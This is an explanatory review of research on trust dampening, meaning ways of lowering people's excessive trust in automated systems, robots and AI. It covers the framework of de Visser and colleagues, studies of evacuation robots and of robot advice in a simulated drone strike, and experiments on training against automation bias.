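# Trust dampening: lowering excessive trust in automated and AI systems

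## What overtrust is and what it means to dampen trust

Trust dampening means deliberately lowering a person's trust in a machine when that trust exceeds what the machine can deliver. The term comes from research on human-robot teams, which is part of human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. People can overtrust autopilots, decision aids, robots and chatbots, so the measures vary. A robot may announce before a task that it is likely to fail, a cockpit display may show how uncertain a prediction is, or a developer may put a warning beneath a chatbot's medical answer. Each measure is meant to keep people from following the machine when it is wrong.

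Excessive trust has contributed to serious accidents. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people do or do not rely on automated systems, describes two. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The review also describes the opposite problem in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Anyone trying to lower trust has to consider this risk, because a warning that makes one crew check its position may lead another to switch off a system that works.

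### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something if it goes wrong. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged or accepting the diagnosis on the screen. To distinguish the two, Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

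Trust is only one of the factors that affect whether an operator uses a system. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. In one study that Lee and See review, errors by a vehicle navigation aid reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

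The management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which puts it one step closer to behaviour. Lee and See object that this risks confusing the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other influences on what people do. The objection matters for dampening because trust and acceptance can change separately, so researchers who measure only one learn little about the other. For example, a warning can lower people's scores on a trust questionnaire while they go on accepting the machine's advice, and an interface that makes accepting advice slower can reduce acceptance without changing trust.

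### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, though later authors often call the shortfall undertrust. Lee and See advise designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

They add two properties that describe how finely trust follows capability. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust separates more capable from less capable automation. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its capability at a particular moment. Suppose a translation program gets 95 percent of everyday sentences right and 60 percent of legal ones. A user who expects about 80 percent from both may be roughly calibrated on average but not know which sentences to check. A general warning would lower that user's trust in both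 kinds of sentence, while one shown only on legal text would help the user tell them apart.

Loss of trust can also spread beyond the part of a system that caused it. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants supervised four automated agents that made judgements about images. For some participants, all four agents were always right; for others, one was right only 70 percent of the time. Participants who received information about the agents' performance trusted the faulty agent much less than the other three, as they should have. But they also trusted the three faultless agents less, and checked their work more often, than informed participants whose agents were all faultless. Informed participants still made more accurate decisions than uninformed ones when an agent was faulty. In older studies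 covered by Lee and See's review, however, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent controllers. How far a loss of trust spreads probably depends on how separate the parts look to the user.

Overtrust is a gap between trust and capability, so improving the machine can close it, just as lowering trust can. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that keeps one score for the user's trust and another for the machine while a system is running. When users overtrusted the system, corrections narrowed the gap all six times because they raised the machine's score, but users' trust also rose in three of those cases. When overtrusting users received a complementary explanation instead, their trust rose three out of four times and the gap narrowed only once. These counts are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that giving people more information will lower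 their trust.

### Misuse, disuse and the four outcomes

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reported that research had found operators often do both. Parasuraman and Riley's definition of disuse sets no minimum duration, but it is useful to keep the term for lasting neglect and to count single rejections of good advice separately.

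For single decisions there are four possible outcomes.

| | The user accepts | The user rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The system is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong answers that the user accepts. The under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. The two rates have different denominators.

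In a hypothetical case, a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. The user accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so the under-reliance rate is 10 percent and the over-reliance rate is 80 percent. After a designer adds a warning, the user accepts 56 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance halves to 40 percent, but under-reliance triples to 30 percent. The effect is selective, as a designer would hope, because acceptance falls more for wrong answers (40 percentage points) than for right ones (20 points).

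Whether the warning helps the user depends on what happens after the user rejects an answer. If users can look up every question whose answer they rejected and always find the right one, the number of correct final answers rises from 84 to 92. If they have to work alone and get half of those questions right, it falls from 78 to 74. In the second case the warning does harm even though it works selectively, because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one. With the same figures, the warning might still be justified in a cockpit, where one accepted error can do far more harm than several needless checks.

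Evaluating any attempt to dampen trust therefore means checking both whether over-reliance fell and whether under-reliance rose. Showing only that people followed the machine less often does not establish either.

A high over-reliance rate does not prove that trust is excessive. Lee and See point out that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though it will sometimes lead to bad outcomes, and that operators who check it only occasionally may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. Some users cannot tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones and do worse alone than the system does. They get the best results by accepting every answer, even though their over-reliance rate is then 100 percent.

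### The framework of de Visser and colleagues

Research on trust in machines borrowed the term "dampening" from research on couples. The psychologist John Gottman tracked how trust between partners changed from moment to moment, and identified strategies for repairing trust that was too low and dampening trust that was too high. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) proposed using both kinds of strategy for people who work with robots, a term they use broadly to include software agents and other AI systems.

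Parts of the idea predate the 2020 framework. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, used the term assurance for any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that affects a user's trust, whether by raising or lowering it. Trust repair already had its own framework, which Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, trace to a 2018 paper by Ewart de Visser, Richard Pak and Tyler Shaw. Following that paper, they define repair as an act by which an autonomous system tries to raise a person's trust after a violation has lowered it. The 2020 framework covered dampening, transparency and explanation as well as repair, but the surge of studies that followed was on repair.

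In the 2020 model, each partner holds a trust stance towards the other, more open or more closed depending on the task. People adjust this stance as they watch how the machine performs, which de Visser and colleagues call passive calibration. In active calibration, the machine estimates how well it will perform and what its human partner expects, then acts if the two differ. The results of these exchanges add up to what they call relationship equity, a running balance of goodwill between the partners. A relationship with a large positive balance can withstand a failure that would damage a weaker one. The model is theoretical, and de Visser and colleagues deliberately left open how to measure trust and offered propositions for others to test.

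De Visser and colleagues' glossary describes dampening as behaviour "aimed at reducing trustworthiness" and at closing the other party's trust stance. Taken literally, this would mean making the machine perform worse, so "trustworthiness" must mean trustworthiness as the user perceives it. They define dampening as a reaction to either a lucky guess by the machine or a mistake that nobody noticed. In both cases, the machine has appeared more capable than it is. If an image classifier labels a blurred photograph correctly by chance, the user will overestimate how well it handles blurred photographs. Similarly, a reader who never checks a summary will count it as a success even if it contains an invented figure.

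Both events are hard for a machine to act on because it would have to detect its own luck or error. A system that did find an unnoticed error would presumably correct it, but the effect on trust is uncertain. Across all nine corrections in *CRiDiT*, the user's trust rose five times and fell three times. *CRiDiT* suggests that trust fell because a correction can reveal a flaw the user had missed.

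The framework lists six methods of dampening:

- lowering expectations, by warning that the system may not perform well under the present circumstances
- expressing reduced confidence about the task in hand
- giving caveats, that is, stating that the system cannot do certain tasks
- conveying limitations, with an account of what the system can do, in which domain and under what conditions
- asking for help when the system cannot work out what to do or how to do it
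- timely warnings of a possible limitation, early enough for teammates to take over part of the work

A disclaimer is a caveat or statement of limits that stays the same from case to case. An uncertainty cue is a signal that varies with the likelihood of error in the present case, and an expression of reduced confidence is useful only if it varies in this way. A disclaimer gives the user no more reason to doubt a wrong answer than a right one, so unless it prompts the user to check, any fall in over-reliance will probably come with a rise in under-reliance.

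Elsewhere in the paper, de Visser and colleagues add other methods, such as showing the user what a failure looks like or giving a history of the system's performance. They count the history as a form of transparency too. In all six listed methods, the message comes from the machine itself, but a trainer, a regulator or the layout of a screen can also lower trust.

### When to dampen and when to repair

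De Visser and colleagues use signal detection to work out when a machine should act. Signal detection sorts judgements by whether a signal was present and whether the observer reported one. Here the signal is a trust violation, an action or omission by the machine that does not fit the partner's current trust stance. The scheme sorts cases by whether a violation occurred and whether the machine anticipated it.

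A hospital robot that carries medicines might sometimes stall in crowded corridors. If it predicts trouble, warns the nurse that it may get stuck, and then does get stuck, the outcome is a hit. Dampening is suited to this case because the warning lowers the nurse's expectations before the failure, and the robot can refer back to the warning afterwards. If the robot stalls without having predicted it, the outcome is a miss. The nurse expected a delivery, so her trust drops and needs repair, for instance through an apology that explains the cause. De Visser and colleagues think misses may be the most frequent outcome in practice. When the robot foresees no trouble and meets none, they call the outcome a correct rejection and see no need for specific action, though general transparency about how the robot works can still help.

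The remaining case is the false alarm, in which the robot warns the nurse and then gets through without difficulty. De Visser and colleagues see some benefit in this, since lowered expectations may lead the operator to guide the machine more closely. But they worry that a machine that repeatedly lowers expectations without cause may lose trust over time, including trust that it deserved.

Experience with ordinary alarms gives some support to this worry. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and observe that designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. When failures are rare, even a predictor that catches most of them can give mostly false warnings. Suppose the robot fails on 20 of 1,000 trips. Its predictor catches 18 of those failures but also triggers a warning on one in ten of the 980 trips that go well.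 The nurse then hears 116 warnings, and 98 of them are needless. She may decide that the robot is much worse than it is, or she may decide that the warnings mean nothing, so that even an accurate one will not lower her trust. Lost trust also may not recover by itself. Lee and See describe a feedback loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, and then trust and use it even less.

The scheme suits warnings given before an event, but it does not fit well with the two events in the definition of dampening, lucky successes and errors that the user overlooks. De Visser and colleagues also treat unusually good performance as a violation, so a lucky success that the machine did not predict would count as a miss. The repair they prescribe for misses would then raise trust when it should fall. An overlooked error creates no mismatch that the user can see, so it would seem to count as a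 correct rejection, which requires no action from the machine.

De Visser and colleagues are inconsistent about when dampening happens. They define it as reactive, but they also use the word for a system that lowers expectations before an action it predicts will fail. They recommend dampening especially when people first use a new machine, because people tend to start with high expectations. Later work no longer restricts dampening to reactive steps. For De Visser, Momen and colleagues, dampening lowers trust that is too high and repair raises trust that is too low. *Trust Dampening and Trust Promoting* (Huang and Li, 2023) divides all trust calibration between people and robots into a pathway that reduces excessive trust and a pathway that raises low trust. In this wider sense, dampening is any deliberate step that lowers trust when it is too high, whether the step comes before a failure,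 after a lucky success or without any particular event prompting it. The step has to convey accurate information about the machine, or it will turn calibrated trust into undertrust.

### Does dampening make trust more resilient?

De Visser and colleagues predict that a person's trust will hold up better after errors if the machine anticipates them and adjusts the person's expectations beforehand. They reason that failures damage trust by surprising the user. A user who expects one failure in ten has to revise their expectations much less after a failure than a user who expects success every time.

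The human–robot collaboration study *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) supports this mechanism. More severe failures reduced trust more, and trust fell more sharply when a failure followed a mild one than when it followed a severe one. The suggested explanation is that people still expect a fairly stable robot after a mild failure, but already expect unreliability after a severe one. This falls well short of showing that dampening works, because expectations were lowered by a failure that had already damaged trust, not by a warning. Trust also has less room to fall after a severe failure, which could explain part of the pattern.

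*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work which found that people are less disappointed in a robot, and judge it more favourably, when their initial expectations are low than when it has been oversold. Lee and See likewise report that people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small fault with unpredictable results can hurt trust more than a large but constant error.

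Other results in their review point the other way. Trust was more resilient when automation began reliably and then got worse than when it began badly and improved. After a poor start, trust and reliance stayed lower even once reliability had risen. If first impressions matter that much, people could trust a system less long after it begins by describing its weaknesses. But these studies varied how well the automation worked, and a warning from a system that then performs well may leave a different impression from a run of early failures.

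Resilient trust is also not always desirable. When a failure shows that the machine is worse than its warnings implied, trust ought to fall. A warning vague enough to cover every possible failure could keep trust steady through all of them without teaching the user when to stop relying on the machine.

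## Robots that people followed despite signs they were unreliable

Two sets of experiments suggest that people often do not lower their expectations of a machine when they watch it fail or when it warns them that it may, although De Visser and colleagues' framework assumes that they do. In one set, people in a mock fire followed a guide robot that had lost its way minutes earlier. In the other, people changed their decisions about whether to kill because a robot disagreed with them, even though its advice was random and it had told them it could be wrong.

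### The evacuation robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it do badly at an easier task. They recruited volunteers at Georgia Tech, most of them college students, who did not know there would be an emergency. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered it. It led some volunteers straight there, but with others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The volunteer then completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

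When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs, was in another direction. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. Thirteen of them had the efficient robot and 13 had the one that got lost, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers. The earlier failure made no visible difference, but the groups were too small to rule out some effect. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in 18.

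The researchers then tried more obvious failures on 16 more people. With some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them that it had broken down. With six others, the robot gave bad directions during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most of these six still did not go back the way they had come. Of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to the count Robinette gave Watry (2016) in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the 16 additional people must have done so too. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) implies that two people left, not three.

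Following the robot was less clearly a mistake. In the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had entered by, so heading for the back of the building was defensible. The robot's directions were plainly wrong only when it pointed to the dark room, and only six people faced that situation. The experiment is good evidence that a poor record did not deter people from following the robot, but weak evidence of how often they would follow one into danger. It also cannot show whether people would reject good directions after a warning, because almost nobody rejected any.

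### The same failure in a simulation

The same researchers had found the opposite online, where people were less likely to follow a robot after it failed. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a guide robot. Self-reported trust was 53 percent lower after poor guidance in the first maze than after good guidance, and people who reported trust were much more likely to use the robot. A single failure made participants 50 percent less likely to follow the robot when the task was an emergency with a deadline for survival, but only 30 percent less likely when the incentive was a cash bonus. Some participants in the bonus version said they used the robot again despite not trusting it because it was better than no guidance.

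A virtual office simulation resembled the mock fire more closely. In it, the robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room before an emergency began. Wagner and colleagues report that trust and willingness to follow the robot also fell sharply in this setting. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling actual danger may make people rely on a robot more, perhaps because they hand over responsibility for the decision.

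Some participants in the real building may have followed the robot because they saw no alternative. Few noticed the exit sign, whereas in the virtual office the robot asked participants whether they wanted it to guide them, so all of them knew they had a choice. Wagner and colleagues concede that participants who saw no alternative were not deciding whether to trust the robot, and that earlier research has found people passive and ready to take instructions in emergencies.

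Later work fits this reading. The experiment in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) surprised a total of 112 participants with a smoke alarm, and about 95 percent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. If nearly everyone follows a robot that offers to lead them out, a robot's bad record has to overcome a very strong tendency to follow it. Other people may be able to overcome that tendency. In a simulation described by *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most participants followed a crowd running to a different exit instead of following the robot.

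### Random advice on whether to kill

Wagner also worked on an experiment in which participants had to make a choice every time. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 sites, some occupied by enemy fighters and some by civilians. At each site, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried.

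Before the first site, the robot told participants that it was programmed to process this kind of image but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. At each site, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence. The robot then agreed half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. Participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They never learned whether their answers were correct.

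In the first experiment, 66 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot in the room and 69 worked with a projection of it. The two groups did not differ in how far they followed its advice. The second experiment compared three on-screen robots, ranging from the same humanoid to a machine that displayed its verdicts in a text box.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
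| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first identification in the missile decision when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them. Because there were only two possible answers, a robot that disagreed was right only when the participant was wrong, which was about a third of the time. The losses of 18 and 24 percentage points are for trials in which the robot disagreed. Its agreement had almost no effect, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large.

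People were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and more likely to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

### Why people went along

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* lists several explanations besides excessive trust, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, been polite to the robot, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. They were also young, and may have been more willing than most people to trust technology. The mock fire does not rule out any of these explanations. Participants rated its realism low, and some told the researchers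 that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

Time pressure could also have contributed. Robinette and his colleagues suspected that under pressure the robot had become an "authority figure". But in the drone task, participants deferred to a robot even though they could think for as long as they liked once the image had come back.

One machine showed its verdicts in a text box and did not react to people's choices. People changed 65.1 percent of their identifications when it disagreed with them, compared with 67.9 percent when the humanoid did. The similar rates also make politeness a less likely explanation, because people trying to spare a robot's feelings should have changed their answers far less often for the text-box machine. A wish to do what the experimenters seemed to expect could still explain both figures.

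Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants deferred because they thought the robot was competent. Those who rated it as more intelligent switched more often, and participants in the second experiment rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. But they gave these ratings after the task, when they may have wanted to justify what they had done. Wagner and colleagues suspect that participants in the mock fire were also justifying their actions when 81 percent of them said that following the robot meant they trusted it. People can also go along with a robot they do not trust. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in.

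The belief that nothing was at stake is harder to rule out as an explanation, because everyone in the drone task knew it was a simulation. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and participants reported taking the task seriously. Their greater reluctance to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" supports those reports. But the study does not show what a trained operator would do with real lives at risk, and the researchers call for studies with military, police and medical staff.

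Participants may have been sensibly taking advice after a poor view, which is the explanation that most complicates the charge of overtrust. When two observers disagree, it makes sense to go with the one who is more often right. Participants had seen each image for well under a second and felt unsure. Their robot partner was not actually processing the images, but it said it processed such images, turned towards the screen as if to look at them, and had agreed with participants in the practice trial.

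The robot disagreed with participants half the time, which is weaker evidence that it was faulty than Holbrook and colleagues suggest. Suppose the participant is right with probability *p*, the robot with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This equals one half only if *p* or *q* is one half. Agreement on half the trials is therefore a sign that one of them is guessing, but it doesn't show which one, and a participant who found the task hard might well conclude it was the human. There were also only 12 trials. A participant who is right 72 percent of the time and a robot that is right 90 percent of the time would agree on about eight of them, which is hard to tell from the six that participants saw.

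This was still overtrust by the definition used here, because participants thought the robot was good at a task it could not do at all. But they had been given reasons to think so. The results show how easily a plausible presentation can create overtrust in people who have no way of checking. They show much less about whether people ignore evidence that a machine performs badly.

### When errors do make people suspicious

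People do become wary of a robot when they can see its mistakes for themselves. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science Robotics*, in which 50 people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed motionless with others. *Expressive robots engage people more* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the expressive version engaged people more deeply and appeared to raise their expectations.

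Errors reduced trust in the robot and its influence on decisions, whether or not it was expressive, but participants' bodies responded differently to the two kinds of robot. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that tracks broken expectations and one that helps people infer what others intend, and their activity became more coordinated. This coordination predicted a rise in the hormone oxytocin, which in turn predicted lower trust and less willingness to take advice. Ayaz and colleagues interpret oxytocin as a marker of suspicion in this setting. All the participants were young men, and the links between brain activity, oxytocin and trust are correlations.

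Pepper's errors differed from those in the other two experiments in ways that probably matter. They happened in the conversation where people had to decide whether to take its advice, and anyone could recognise an illogical suggestion. The guide robot made its mistake earlier, in a different task, and participants may not have seen bad driving as evidence that it did not know where the exits were. Participants could not see the drone robot's errors. In the mock fire, too, only an error during the emergency persuaded anyone not to follow the guide robot.

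### What a single general warning can do

The drone robot told people that it was fallible, but they still reversed most of the answers it disputed. This disclaimer was not enough to prevent excessive trust, though it may have lowered reliance somewhat. Holbrook and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it did, because they had no comparison group that did not hear it.

There are good reasons to expect the robot's admission that it was fallible to have so little effect. "Fallible" can describe a robot that is wrong one time in 20 or one that is guessing. The robot made the admission once, then gave a definite opinion at all 12 sites. In the first experiment, it repeated its agreement or disagreement just before each decision about the missile. Participants never learned the right answers, so they never saw an error that confirmed the warning.

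The experimenter's remark that the guide robot had broken down was more specific and came only minutes before the alarm, but it did not reliably stop people from following the robot either. It may have lowered their trust in the robot's driving but not in its directions. Robinette and his colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", which requires a signal at the time of the fault. In slides on the group's trust-repair simulations, Wagner also reports that the timing of a message mattered and that messages shown too briefly did not work. Researchers on Penn State's *CAREER* project are now trying to develop evacuation robots that actively prevent overtrust.

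To test the effect of a general warning, researchers would have to give it to only some participants and use a robot whose advice is at least somewhat useful. In the drone task, the best policy was to ignore the robot completely, so a warning that made people reject all of the robot's advice would have looked like a complete success.

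## Training that lets people experience or review a system's errors

A warning that a machine can fail may have more effect on people who have already noticed it failing. The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in a series of experiments. They told all participants that an automated aid could be wrong, but let only some of them experience a failure before the one used to test them. The aid was nearly always right, so participants could not do well simply by ignoring it, whereas ignoring the drone robot would have worked.

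### The life-support task

Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within a safe range. It normally ran by itself, but occasionally a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor broke. The automated aid then raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and recommended what to do. Participants chose a repair order from a menu. The repair took 60 seconds and worked only if the diagnosis was right. Meanwhile, they had to control the faulty subsystem by hand, record a gas reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

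Operators can check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the clicks record what each person looked at. Manzey's group worked out which readings a participant would need to verify each diagnosis, then calculated what share of them the participant had opened before ordering the repair. A score of one meant a complete check, and zero meant that the participant had accepted the diagnosis without looking at anything relevant. The group referred to insufficient checking as complacency.

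In the group's first full experiment, published in 2008, 24 people used the aid. Some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, and the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not always completely. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that when the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21 percent of participants followed it. That is only five people, too few to say much about whether training reduced over-reliance as well as complacency.

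### Missed alarms and wrong advice

A diagnostic aid can fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by staying silent when something breaks. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey examined whether experiencing silent failures also makes people more careful about diagnoses. During training, one group of engineering students used an aid that missed two of ten faults, while the other group's aid caught all ten. The researchers had the first group write down every fault and gave them feedback to make sure they noticed both misses. In the later test, 23 students dealt with 14 faults over 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

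Students who had experienced missed alarms in training watched the system more closely while the aid reported nothing wrong. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for students who had only been told that failures were possible. In the test, 18 percent of the students who had experienced missed alarms overlooked the first one, compared with 80 percent of the other group. The gap had almost closed by the second missed alarm, apparently because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first. Training let people learn this before a failure could do damage, which matters a good deal in a plant where the first undetected fault might cause an accident. However, these percentages come from groups of only about ten people.

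This extra care did not extend to the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and 74 percent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost equal numbers from each group. In the research group's earlier work, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Research on simpler alarms shows a similar pattern. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), people who see an alarm miss hazards become less willing to take its silence to mean all is well, while frequent false alarms make them less ready to act when it sounds.

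Wariness of one function did not spread to the other, which is specificity in Lee and See's sense. This mostly helps dampening, whereas distrust of one faulty image-judging agent had spread to the faultless ones. But specificity also makes training more laborious. Bahner and colleagues conclude that a programme meant to prevent overtrust in general must include failures of every automated function.

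### One wrong diagnosis, remembered for two hours

The best evidence that experiencing an error reduces over-reliance comes from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 engineering students. The diagnostic aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail followed this last diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

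| | Only told that failures could happen | Had met a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm (Bahner and colleagues) | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm (Bahner and colleagues) | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis after training with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | about 74% | about 74% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis after an earlier wrong diagnosis (Manzey and colleagues) | 20% | 5% |

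The fall from 20 to 5 percent is based on a total of 11 errors, so its true size is uncertain. The early failure also happened during the session, not in training, though a trainer could easily stage the same event.

Among students who worked with the aid for the full two hours, trust dropped sharply after the early failure, then climbed over about 20 correct diagnoses, though it never quite reached the level of students who had seen no failure. The students who had seen the failure checked more throughout, opening an average of 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. If the researchers had measured only trust, they might have concluded that the failure's effect was fading. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that two hours is very short compared with the months or years an operator spends with a real system.

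The amount of over-reliance that training has to correct also varies widely. In the first experiment in the 2012 paper, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid after an explicit warning to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. None had seen it fail. When it finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of them (43 percent) followed it. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of 14 students working without an aid did so correctly. Among people who had received a warning but had never seen a wrong diagnosis, the over-reliance rate was 43 percent in this experiment, 20 percent in the next, and about 74 percent in the study by Bahner and colleagues. Trainers therefore cannot expect the benefit measured in one of these experiments to be the same elsewhere.

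### Looking without noticing

People can check more information without examining it more carefully. In that first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked them what they had seen. Six of the 11 students who accepted it had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

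Training that rewards people for opening the right readings could therefore produce operators who click through them without taking them in, so trainers would do better to ask what the readings showed. This problem also helps explain why a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice override other information. The later experiment suggests that experience of failure can make such errors rarer, but two students followed the wrong diagnosis even after seeing the aid fail.

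### When people cannot check

Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues reported how often students who had experienced failures later rejected a correct diagnosis, so their experiments do not directly show whether under-reliance rose. Some results suggest that it did not rise much. In the first of the two 2012 experiments, students with an aid sent the right repair order first nearly 100 percent of the time when its diagnosis was correct, compared with about 91 percent for students without one. Students who had been warned but had not seen a failure therefore rejected very little good advice. In the second experiment, students who had experienced an early failure checked more but did not take significantly longer to order a repair.

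However, the task made it easy to keep good advice. The readings showed whether a diagnosis was right, so an operator who doubted a correct one could confirm it with a few clicks, usually by opening two to four readings. Many users of automated advice have no such test, so doubting an answer may simply mean rejecting it.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied a task closer to this situation. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. People have similarly abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it err, even though it outperformed them. Experiencing errors had led the Berlin students to check more, but it led the Cameron students to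 trust the aid too little.

Explaining why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust, but it also made people rely on the aid more, even when this was not warranted. This is a serious objection to any training that explains a system's mistakes, as most trainers would probably want to do. People may see an error with a known cause as an understandable lapse instead of a sign of low ability. The explanation therefore corrects undertrust in a good aid but restores unwarranted trust in a poor one.

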